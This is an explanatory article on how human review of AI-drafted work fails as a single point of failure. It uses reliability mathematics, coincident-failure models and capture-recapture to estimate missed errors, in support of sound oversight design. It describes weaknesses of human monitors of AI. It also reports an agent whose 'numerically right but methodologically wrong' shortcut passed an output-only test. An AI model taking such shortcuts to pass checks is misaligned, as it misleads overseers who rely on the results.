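# Single points of failure in human-supervised AI workflows

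## What it means for a workflow to depend on one operator

Many organisations now use an AI model to draft work, such as letters, diagnoses or changes to a program. A person checks each draft and corrects any errors before releasing it. Lawyers and regulators often call this person a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require some kind of human oversight or involvement. Reliability theory, the part of engineering that studies how systems fail when their components fail, can help assess how much protection that person gives.

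An investment analyst with 1,000 clients might write one set of instructions and have a model draft a report for every client from the account data. The analyst then reads each draft, fixes what looks wrong and sends it out. Nobody else reads a report before the client does. The analyst is the *operator*, the person who supervises a model's work and whom the organisation expects to find and fix its errors. This is a *one-operator workflow*, in which a model produces the work and one operator is the only check before it takes effect.

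Suppose 50 of the drafts contain a wrong figure and the analyst spots 40 of them. The analyst's *miss rate*, the share of the errors present that a checker lets through, is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and ten clients receive a wrong report. Engineers have separate terms for the stages of such an event, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI systems. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, such as the model misreading a table. An error is a deviation in the state of the system, such as the wrong return in the draft. A failure is a violation of what the service promised, and it happens here when the analyst, who is the only check on the draft, misses the error and the client receives the report.

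A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, because nothing else does its job. When the analyst overlooks a wrong figure, the model must also have made a mistake, so the analyst is strictly a single point of failure for the checking, not for the whole process. But if the analyst spoils a correct report or requests the wrong one, that mistake alone makes the process fail, however good the model is.

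A workflow depends on one operator when the operator corrects the model and nothing in the process corrects the operator. This depends on how the workflow is built, so an analyst who misses one error in a thousand is as much a single point of failure as one who misses one in five, although far fewer clients will suffer for it. This does not mean the reports would be better without an operator. In the example, 40 more wrong reports would have gone out.

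An *independent check* would change the structure. A check is independent if it is no more likely to miss an error when another part of the process has made or missed that error. A colleague who recomputes each return from the account records, without seeing the draft, comes close. A colleague who skims reports that the analyst has already approved may not, because the approval is a reason to relax and a figure that looked plausible to the analyst can look plausible to the colleague too. Two parts of a process have *coincident failures* when they fail on the same item more often than expected from their separate failure rates. A second check adds less when coincident failures are more common.

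### Three ways an operator can fail

The most obvious way for a sole operator to fail is to miss an error the model made. Whether reviewing a draft is easier than writing one depends on what the reviewer has to know. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, contrasts narrow AI tools with general-purpose models. A narrow tool returns a score on a well-defined task, with a known accuracy, and the human only has to decide whether the score makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so to find an error, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.

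In the analyst's case, a sentence giving a portfolio's return as 4.1% reads just as smoothly when the true return is 1.4%, so the analyst has to check it against the account data. A thousand such checks use up much of the time that the model was supposed to save. The paper concludes that it is incoherent to expect the full productivity gain and full human oversight of the same work, which seems too strong as a general rule. Some errors, such as a report addressed to the wrong client, are easy to recognise, and checking for them takes less time than doing the work. The argument holds where recognising the error means redoing the analysis. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for information themselves, so they may not check the data even when they have time.

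An organisation can easily overlook this weakness because the operator is visibly present. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. It proposes testing directly whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need, and enough protection from their own organisation to use them.

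An operator can also make a *false correction*, a change that turns correct output into wrong output. For example, a draft may correctly report a 3% loss for a fund that normally gains, and the analyst, taking the minus sign for a typo, deletes it. The miss rate does not include false corrections, because there was no model error to miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, and it reserves the most demanding grade of effective oversight for people who intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones alone. In a one-operator workflow, the operator reviews the model's text, but nobody else reviews the operator's edits before release.

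Finally, the operator can give the model a wrong instruction and then judge the result by it. Suppose the analyst tells the model to compare every portfolio with a stock index, although half the clients hold mostly bonds. The model does so correctly, and the analyst passes all 1,000 reports after checking that each contains the comparison and that the arithmetic is right. This is a *specification error*, a mistake in the request that remains even in work that meets the request perfectly. Wang and colleagues' scheme for analysing failed runs of AI agents has a matching category, for cases where the brief was defective at the outset and the agent could not have known. Careful reading does not catch the error, because the operator reads with the same misunderstanding that produced the instruction. A wrong instruction can also spoil every report it applies to, whereas a misread table spoils only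 one, and the resulting consistency may look reassuring.

### Correction inside the workflow and outside it

An operator can be the last check within a workflow even though clients may later complain, auditors may sample old files, and courts may award damages. These are external corrections because they come after the output has been released and taken effect. Correction is internal only if it happens before release, whoever does it. An auditor who examines reports before they go out is therefore part of the workflow, but is outside it when reviewing them six months later.

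Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. Systemic oversight looks across many tasks, as when a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties; a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. Oversight over longer periods often uses data from days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm. An organisation can therefore formally have several layers of oversight and still depend on one person to check an individual output before it takes effect.

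The value of external correction depends on whether anyone notices the error and whether its effect can be undone. If a client spots a wrong figure in a report, the analyst can correct and reissue it. But if the client has already sold a holding because of that figure, the corrected report does not reverse the sale. Feedback on errors can also be slow and hard to trace to a particular decision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that helps clinical staff obtain approval from insurers. Its developers get feedback on correctness only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval.

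### What operators of AI agents do

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can turn a goal into a plan and carry it out. Checking an agent involves more than reading a finished text. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied this work, partly through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists turn ordinary laboratory tasks into repeatable tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it.

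Of these practices, auditing best fits the laboratory's routine, since the team runs agents under set conditions and then examines outputs, logs and failures. In one task, an agent compared how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct procedure was to average the speeds for each fly and then average across flies. Judged on its output alone, the agent would have passed, because its values fell within the test's tolerance. When the team checked the procedure, they found that the agent had used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group mean. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

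Following the procedure takes a lot of reading, though. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to name the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log. An analyst with 1,000 logs of that length would have more than seven million words to read.

Monitoring means watching the work as it happens and stepping in. The laboratory does not watch its agents continuously, so the fieldwork shows only what a monitor would need to look for. In Ryo's example, an agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. A quick plot should show the left and right legs alternating; if they do not, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. But an agent that passes data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero,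 and MATLAB, which counts from one, can shift every label by one video frame if it does not adjust for the difference. The code then runs without errors, and the plot can still look right.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 87% of agents' tool actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks. New users of Claude Code tend to approve each step and interrupt about 5% of steps, while experienced users let it run and interrupt about 9%. These figures measure how often people supervise and intervene, not how many errors they miss.

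Steering covers the instructions, limits and permissions that people set before a run, and specification errors enter at this stage. The laboratory team argued over how much method to put into a prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, the project's supervisor, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a one-operator workflow, a sparse prompt leaves the method to the agent, and the operator must then discover what the agent assumed. If the operator specifies the method in detail instead, the agent receives any mistakes in it.

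Passi and Singh's cases come from one laboratory that was deliberately testing agents, and they don't provide a miss rate. The cases also involve a team of several people who discussed the prompts and reviewed the runs together, whereas a lone operator would have had to do all of that work.

### How common the arrangement is

Pan and colleagues give the broadest picture of agents in actual use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. The survey asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. Only 31 answered this question, and 74% of them, or about 23, ticked human evaluation, a category that included expert review, manual checking of citations, crowdsourced ratings and deliberate attempts to break the system. About half of the 31 also used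 a model as a judge. Pan and colleagues conclude that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but the question didn't ask which method respondents mainly relied on. The interviews give a clearer picture of how humans supervise agents. In production, agents commonly suggest an action and a human expert approves it, as when engineers decide whether to carry out an agent's recommendation for a live computer system.

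By contrast, human steps appear to be rare in public templates for n8n, a platform where users build automated workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 of these templates that contain a language model. Only 167 (2.78%) had a detectable human step between the model and an outside action such as sending an email. In 1,592, the model's output could reach the action directly, and in 2,509 it passed only through automatic logic such as a filter or a format check. Most of the rest had no path from the model to an outside action, and excluding them raises the share with a human step to only about 4%.

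Public templates are often demonstrations, and Tang and colleagues read the designs without observing them in use. Their method can also miss a person who does not appear in the diagram. In one template they describe, a model writes replies to incoming mail and the workflow saves them as Gmail drafts. The design has no approval step, but the mailbox owner still has to send the replies. Another template requests approval by Slack or email and refers the matter to a manager if no one answers. This covers an approver who is away, but there is no similar safeguard for when an approver accepts a bad text.

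Neither study counts the people who do the checking, so neither can give the share of workflows that depend on a single operator. Data from software development come closer to such a count, because the website GitHub keeps a public record of who reviewed each pull request (a proposed change to a program). Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that for 40.1% of pull requests written by agents, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable share for human-written changes was 21.5%.

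Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Among those with a recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed 59% and humans alone reviewed 10%. The 61% figure depends heavily on the choice of projects. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the humans'. A developer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so a missing review does not prove that nobody looked.

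The trend is also hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. They also found that agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as an author reviewing their own work. That developer is the operator, because they wrote the instruction and then judged the result by it, so their approval cannot serve as an independent check on a specification error.

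## The arithmetic of one checker and of two

Three rates determine how many wrong outputs leave a one-operator workflow. The model's error rate, p, is the share of its outputs that are wrong, and m is the operator's miss rate. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the operator spoils. If the operator fixes every error they find, the share of outputs that are wrong on release is

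p·m + (1 − p)·f

The first term covers model errors the operator missed, and the second covers correct outputs the operator changed for the worse.

Suppose that for the analyst with 1,000 client reports, p is 5%, m is 30% and f is 0.5%. The model gets 50 reports wrong, and the analyst misses 15 of them. The analyst also spoils about 5 of the 950 correct reports, so about 20 wrong reports go out, compared with 50 if nobody had checked. These rates are illustrative, though experiments on people checking AI output have measured real miss rates.

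Suppose the analyst now checks a better model, with an error rate of 0.5%. The analyst rarely finds an error, so reads less carefully and misses 60% of them. Of the 5 wrong reports, 3 get through. The analyst also introduces errors into about 5 of the 995 correct ones, so about 8 wrong reports go out, compared with 5 if there were no analyst.

Inattention is only part of the reason. If the analyst had kept the miss rate at 30%, the total would still have been about 6.5. False corrections are the bigger problem because they do not become rarer as the model improves, since there are always plenty of correct reports to spoil. However, f might not stay fixed, because someone who reads less probably changes less. If f fell to 0.1% while m rose to 60%, about 4 wrong reports would go out, and the analyst would again do slightly more good than harm.

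### When an operator helps

An operator removes p·(1 − m) of the errors and adds (1 − p)·f, both as shares of all outputs. The operator therefore reduces the number of wrong outputs only if

p·(1 − m) > (1 − p)·f

Solving for p gives a threshold of f/(1 − m + f). With f at 0.5%, an operator who misses 30% of errors helps if the model gets more than about 0.7% of its outputs wrong. For an operator who misses 60%, the threshold is about 1.2%.

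This condition treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, make the same point about programs, where a method that is very good at finding small faults can do little for reliability if it misses the large ones. In the example with the better model, the analyst catches 2 errors and introduces about 5. The analyst is still worth having if the errors caught would have done, on average, more than two and a half times as much harm as the errors introduced. An operator who occasionally catches a disastrous error and sometimes adds a typo can easily exceed that ratio.

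The formula also assumes that every error found gets fixed. If the analyst in the original example fixed only 90% of the 35 errors found, another 3.5 would go out. The simplest adjustment is to count a failed fix as a miss.

### Adding a colleague

Suppose a colleague checks every report after the analyst and also misses 30% of errors. If the colleague's misses are independent of the analyst's, the colleague misses 30% of the 15 errors the analyst missed, so only 4.5 of the model's 50 errors get past both people.

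But more than 4.5 wrong reports go out, because the colleague edits too. The colleague receives about 20 wrong reports, counting the analyst's false corrections, and misses about 6 of them. If the colleague also has a false-correction rate of 0.5%, they introduce mistakes into about 5 of the 980 correct reports. About 11 wrong reports then go out, nearly half of them with a mistake that the colleague made and nobody checked. The colleague has replaced the analyst as a single point of failure for false corrections.

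The organisation could instead change a report only when both people, working separately, ask for the change. That would almost eliminate false corrections, since both people would have to object to the same correct report. But a model error would survive if either person missed it. If each person misses 30% of errors, 51% of errors survive and about 26 wrong reports go out, more than with the analyst alone. The rule does better with the accurate model. If each person misses 60% of errors, about 4 wrong reports go out, against 5 with no operator and 8 with one. Requiring agreement makes more sense than letting either person make a change when false corrections are a larger problem than missed errors.

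These figures all assume that the two people's mistakes are unrelated, which is a strong assumption for missed errors. Suppose that everyone misses 10 of the 50 errors, perhaps because the records both people consult lack a transaction, and that any checker has a 12.5% chance of missing each of the other 40. A checker then misses the 10 hard errors and, on average, 5 of the others, so the average miss rate is still 30%. But the colleague misses the same 10 hard errors as the analyst and, on average, 12.5% of the 5 others that the analyst missed. Both people therefore miss about 10.6 errors, more than twice the 4.5 expected if their mistakes were independent.

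Further checkers barely help. A third person would bring the number down to 10.1, and adding more people would never bring it below 10. Testing the analyst and the colleague separately would not reveal this problem, because each would score 30% with or without it.

The example also shows that a miss rate depends on the errors as well as the operator. Littlewood and colleagues derive the number of faults left after a check as the number present times the average chance of missing one. Common faults count for more in this average than rare ones, so it changes with the mix of errors. If a new model made none of the 40 easier errors but still made the 10 hard ones, its error rate would fall from 5% to 1%, but the analyst's miss rate would rise from 30% to 100%. The analyst would be reading as carefully as before but would only add errors.

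### Why separate work is not enough

The analyst and the colleague in this example never speak to each other or see each other's notes. They still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. They hoped the versions would fail independently.

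Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For any input x, such as one set of sensor readings, θ(x) is the share of their programs that would fail on it. They then pick two programs at random. On any particular input, the two fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Over all the inputs that occur in use, the chance that both fail is the average of θ². That is at least as large as the square of the average of θ, and the difference is the variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. Across all inputs, the two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

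They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, under another each has a 60% chance, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall. If the tosses were independent, both coins would land tails 25% of the time, but the true figure is half of 16% plus half of 36%, or 26%. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, and so makes it more likely that the other coin will land tails.

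The same reasoning applies to checkers if x is an error and θ(x) is the share of checkers who would miss it. In the example, θ is 100% for a fifth of the errors and 12.5% for the rest. The square of θ's average is 0.09 and its variance is 0.1225, for a total of 0.2125. Multiplying that total by the 50 errors gives the 10.6 that escaped.

The effect can matter even when the average failure rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case, using a distribution they thought plausible but that no one had measured. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause at most 10% of programs to fail. Each program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. An engineer who assumed independent failures would specify five versions to get the whole system's failure rate below one in a billion, but the system would need seventeen. Later experiments with real programs,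 including one by Knight and Leveson, found that separately written versions tended to fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding versions can make a system worse, but this result depends on majority voting. Suppose 60% of people would miss a certain error. The chance that a majority misses it is 65% with three people and 68% with five. When one person's catch is enough to fix an error, an extra checker cannot increase the number of missed errors but can still add false corrections.

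### Checkers who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. Two teams that have to use different methods may find different inputs difficult. A covariance therefore replaces the variance. It is positive if the teams tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if one tends to struggle where the other does well. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods could, at least in theory, fail together less often than independent ones would.

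Littlewood and colleagues later applied both models to finding faults in a single program, which is closer to what an operator does. They say the better-than-independent result may be unlikely for programs written by separate teams but is more plausible for fault finding, where the methods can differ more. They illustrated this with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained half of the computer science students taking part to check code by reading it and the other half to test it by running it. Each student examined two simulated programs, each containing eight faults taken from real signalling work. After exclusions, the data covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

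The code checkers missed 42.6% of the faults on average and the testers missed 48.3%, but the two groups often missed different faults. One fault was missed by 81% of the code checkers and only 28% of the testers, while another was missed by 15% of the code checkers and 94% of the testers. Part of this difference came from a rule for converting a train's permitted route into a machine-readable label. When the faulty code involved these routes, the code checkers missed 70% of the faults and the testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, the code checkers missed 33% and the testers missed 55%.

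From these rates one can work out what share of the faults two people would be expected to leave.

| Pair | If their misses were independent | Allowing for which faults each group missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One code checker and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

The testers working alone did worse than the code checkers, but someone who already had one code checker and wanted to add a second person should have added a tester. Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that if two different methods are equally effective when applied twice, using each once is always better than using either twice. When one method is stronger, the better choice depends on the numbers, because a second use of a much stronger method can help more than a single use of a weak one, even if the weak one finds different faults.

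The evidence that mixed pairs do better than independence predicts is weaker than the table suggests. Nobody in the experiment worked in a pair, and the last column assumes that two people looking at the same fault would not have influenced each other. The result also comes entirely from one of the two programs, where the mixed pair would leave 17.9% of faults instead of the 21.7% expected under independence. In the other program, the mixed pair would do slightly worse than independence predicts, leaving 19.9% instead of 19.4%. That is still fewer than the 23.5% that two code checkers would leave, so a different method can be the better choice even when its failures overlap with those of the existing method slightly more than independence predicts.

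### When the model and the operator find the same things hard

The covariance matters even with only one operator. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about AI systems that write, defend and test software, applies it to the party that produces the work and the party that checks it. For each task x, b(x) is the chance that the builder makes an error, and t(x) is the chance that the checker misses that error if it is there. Writing E for an average over all tasks, the share of tasks on which an error is made and missed is

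E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Suppose half of the analyst's 1,000 reports cover simple portfolios and half cover complicated ones. The model gets 1% of the simple reports wrong and 9% of the complicated ones, which averages 5%. The analyst misses 10% of the errors in simple reports and 50% of those in complicated ones, which averages 30%. Of the model's 50 errors, 45 are in the complicated reports, where the analyst misses half, so 23 errors get through. Multiplying the averages gives only 15, because it leaves out the covariance between the model's error rate and the analyst's miss rate, which accounts for the other 8.

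The formula p·m still holds if m is the analyst's miss rate on the errors the model actually makes, which is 23 out of 50, or 46%. A manager who planted errors evenly across simple and complicated reports would measure a miss rate of 30%. With that figure, the formula would give too low a rate of uncaught errors.

Ghanem proposes measuring the gap with a *coincident-failure ratio*. It divides the share of outputs with an undetected error by the share expected if the builder and the checker failed independently. This equals the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. For the analyst, the ratio is 46% divided by 30%, or about 1.5. A value of 1 means independence, and anything higher means the checker is worse at finding this builder's errors than errors in general.

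The ratio can also be below 1. If the analyst instead missed 10% of errors in complicated portfolios and 50% in simple ones, only 7 errors would get through and the ratio would be about 0.5. This is Littlewood and Miller's better-than-independent case, with a model and a person in place of two programs. Such an analyst would catch more of this model's errors than their overall miss rate suggests.

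The ratio measures whether two parts of a process fail together, not whether the process works, so it has to be read together with the miss rate. Because no checker can miss more than 100% of the errors, one who misses 30% of planted errors cannot have a ratio above 3.3. A checker who misses 1% of planted errors could have a ratio of 20 and still catch four-fifths of the builder's errors. A checker who misses 90% of both kinds has a perfect ratio of 1 and is nearly useless.

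There is some reason to expect a person and a model to be less alike than two models because, as Ghanem points out, they learn in different ways, from different material and for different purposes. But he thinks the independence of a particular person from a particular model should be measured, and that the way the work is organised can easily destroy it. Someone who reads the model's answer before forming a view may adopt its assumptions. He therefore predicts a higher ratio when reviewers see the model's verdict before recording their own rather than after. His paper is conceptual and doesn't test this. If he is right, the ordinary one-operator workflow uses the less favourable order, because the operator starts by reading the draft.

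### When one checker influences another

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two people miss the same error only because it is hard to spot. But a colleague who sees the analyst's initials on a report may check it less thoroughly, whether the error in it is hard or easy to spot. Analysts of nuclear power plants have long had to allow for this influence, because plants often rely on one person to check another's work. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final version 1983) distinguishes five levels of dependence between two tasks, from zero to complete.

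Each level has a formula for the chance that someone fails at a task, given that the task before it has failed. With m as the colleague's own miss rate, the standard formulas give these results for the 15 errors that the analyst missed:

| Dependence | Chance that the colleague misses an error the analyst missed | With m = 30% | Errors that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 30% | 4.5 |
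| Low | (1 + 19m)/20 | 33.5% | 5.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m)/7 | 40% | 6.0 |
| High | (1 + m)/2 | 65% | 9.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 15 |

In the three middle formulas, it is as if the colleague automatically repeated the analyst's miss a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise checked as well as usual. That fraction is one in 20 at low dependence, one in seven at moderate dependence, and one in two at high dependence.

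As a result, adding a very good colleague helps less than one might hope. At low dependence, someone who misses only one error in a thousand when working alone would still miss about 5% of the errors the analyst missed. At high dependence, they would miss half. When two people influence each other, an organisation may gain more by separating their work than by finding a better second checker.

Analysts choose a level by judgement rather than measurement, usually by looking at what the two actions have in common. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels do not span the range of possible dependence consistently. The table gives some idea of the problem, since moving from zero to low dependence adds half an error, while moving from moderate to high adds nearly four. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model based instead on how the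 failure of one action changes the circumstances in which people carry out the next.

Judging dependence by how people work together can also mislead, because keeping two checkers apart stops one from influencing the other but doesn't make hard errors easier to find. In the earlier example with ten hard errors, the analyst and the colleague had no contact, so an assessor might well have chosen zero dependence and expected 4.5 errors to escape. The true figure was 10.6, which is worse than the table gives for high dependence.

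### Checking one's own instruction

Complete dependence is normal when operators check their own instructions for specification errors. The analyst who wanted every portfolio compared with a stock index believed that such an index suited all the clients, and approved the reports for the same reason.

Suppose the analyst has a mistaken belief of this kind in 2% of batches. In those batches the analyst writes a wrong instruction and is certain to accept the result. In the other 98%, the analyst understands the clients' needs, writes a correct instruction and would reject a wrong one. So b and t are both 1 in the same 2% of batches and 0 in the rest. Multiplying their averages gives 0.04%, or one bad batch in 2,500. The covariance adds 1.96%, which brings the total to 2%, or one in 50. The analyst writes wrong instructions at the same rate, so the review removes none of them.

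An ordinary test of the analyst's skill would not reveal this. If a manager slipped in wrong instructions written by other people, spread evenly over the batches, the analyst would reject 98% of them. The coincident-failure ratio is 50, the highest possible for someone with a miss rate of 2%. Specification errors also arrive together. If a wrong index spoils 500 clients' reports in one batch out of 50, the average is only 10 wrong reports per batch, fewer than the 15 model errors the analyst missed in the original example, but all 500 are in the same batch.

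Dependence is complete only when the operator's belief is mistaken. An analyst who meant to write "bond index" but typed "stock index" has a good chance of noticing the slip in the reports, because the result isn't what they intended. Even an analyst who deliberately chose the stock index may wonder whether the comparison is fair if a cautious bond portfolio appears to have done terribly against the stock market. In both cases, the operator catches the error using something other than the belief that produced it.

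A second person does not help if their job is to compare the reports with the analyst's instruction, since the reports match it. Software tests and other automatic checks have the same limit. Ghanem argues that they can compare the work only with a stated requirement and cannot settle whether the requirement was right. He leaves that decision to whoever the work is for, while accepting that they may be wrong too. A colleague could catch the analyst's error by learning what the clients hold and want to know, then choosing a comparison before seeing the instruction. How much that helps depends on how many people at the firm share the analyst's belief. If 80% of them think that a stock index suits every client, a colleague picked at random will miss the error 80% of the time.

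## Why one operator cannot count the errors that got through

To use these formulas, a firm would need to know its operator's miss rate, which ordinary records do not contain. The analyst's corrections leave a trace, but a report with an overlooked error looks just like a correct one.

The number of corrections in a log is the number of errors present multiplied by the share the operator catches, and both of those numbers are unknown. Suppose two firms each log 10 corrections in a month. If the model made 11 errors at the first firm and 40 at the second, the first operator missed 1 (9%) and the second missed 30 (75%), yet the managers of both firms see the same log. Similarly, if corrections at one firm fall from 40 a month to 10, the model may have improved, or the operator may have stopped reading closely. Some of the logged edits may also have changed output that was already correct, in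 which case the operator caught even fewer errors than the log suggests.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later making a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works for errors if two reviewers read the same drafts separately.

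Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 28, and 21 of these are the same. B found 21 of A's 30 errors, or 70%. If A's errors were no easier for B than the rest, B found about 70% of all the errors, so the total is about 28 divided by 0.7, or 40. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Reviewer A found 30 errors and reviewer B found 28, and 21 of these were the same. B found 21 of A's 30, an estimated miss rate of 30%, and A found 21 of B's 28, an estimated miss rate of 25%. If B's 28 errors are about 70% of the total, there are about 40 errors. Together the reviewers found 30 + 28 − 21 = 37, so about 3 remain.

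This formula fails when the reviewers find no errors in common, because it then divides by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a version by Chapman that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives an estimate of 39.9 errors. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number. With these counts, the usual 95% range runs from about 37 to 44 errors, so zero to seven could remain.

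B has to read the original drafts, because A's edits would remove the errors that B is supposed to find again. The two also have to agree on what counts as an error. If A flagged three false alarms on top of the 30 real errors, the estimate would rise from 40 to 44. B can read a sample instead of every draft. A firm could give a colleague a random 200 of the 1,000 drafts and apply the resulting miss rate to the analyst's other work.

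### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error A found than one A missed. This is false in the previous section's example, where everyone misses the same 10 of the model's 50 errors and each person also misses a few of the others. The analyst and the colleague find 35 errors each, with about 31 in common, so the formula gives a total of 40. They have found about 39 different errors between them, which would leave fewer than one, but about 11 actually remain. The formula also gives each person a miss rate of 12.5% instead of 30%.

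The firm could not tell from the results whether the assumption of independence holds. Two reviewers produce three counts (errors found by A only, by B only and by both), and the formula has three unknowns (the total and the two miss rates), so the counts fit perfectly either way. If a colleague has seen the analyst's findings, the estimate falls further, because copying increases the overlap. The estimate is too high if the two reviewers tend to find different errors.

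El-Emam and Laitenberger measured the size of the problem by simulating two equally good inspectors checking a document with 30 defects. Each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. Over 1,000 simulated inspections, the median estimate from the basic formula was about 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 30% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two thirds were hard. In the last case, the median estimate was 13 defects instead of 30.

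### How well it worked in software inspection

In software inspection, several people read a program or a design document looking for defects before development continues. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the idea of using the overlap between two testers' finds to estimate the number of defects to a 1973 report by Basin. Eick and colleagues applied it to inspections of software designs in the early 1990s. They did not know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought so. This is weak support, because inspectors cannot tell how many defects they all missed.

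Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on requirements documents whose defects were already known, including a 17-page document for a cash machine that contained 29 defects. Professionals at a NASA centre had inspected the documents individually. The researchers grouped their results into every possible team of each size and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects. The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, even the best method was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of between 5% and 16%. The researchers advise against using capture–recapture with fewer than four inspectors, and most organisations would assign fewer than four people to check a model's drafts.

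El-Emam and Laitenberger view teams of two more favourably because they judge the method by the decision it leads to. In their simulations, Chapman's version led to better decisions than never re-inspecting, which they say was the normal practice. Suppose a firm re-inspects any document in which the inspectors found less than 57% of the defects. If they found 20 out of 30, an estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the firm still correctly passes the document. If they found only 15, the same estimate would put their catch rate at 62.5%, and the firm would wrongly pass the document. Low estimates can only cause this kind of error, so a two-person estimate is better evidence that many errors remain than that few do.

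### Planting errors to test the operator

An organisation with only one operator can measure how often that operator finds errors by placing known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the work. Mills proposed this method for software testing at IBM in 1972. If testers find a certain share of the seeded errors, they have probably found a similar share of the real ones.

Suppose a manager alters one figure in each of 20 drafts and the analyst finds 14 of the changes. The catch rate is 70%, but with only 20 planted errors, the 95% range is about 48% to 85%. If the analyst also corrected 35 real errors, the best estimate is that there were 50 in total and 15 got through, but the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 38. Even if the analyst had found all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

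If the manager planted 200 errors and the analyst found 140, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%, or 11 to 20 missed errors. But that is four times as many errors as the model made, and people who often see errors may read differently from people who rarely do. Before the reports went out, the manager would also have to remove the 60 planted errors that the analyst missed.

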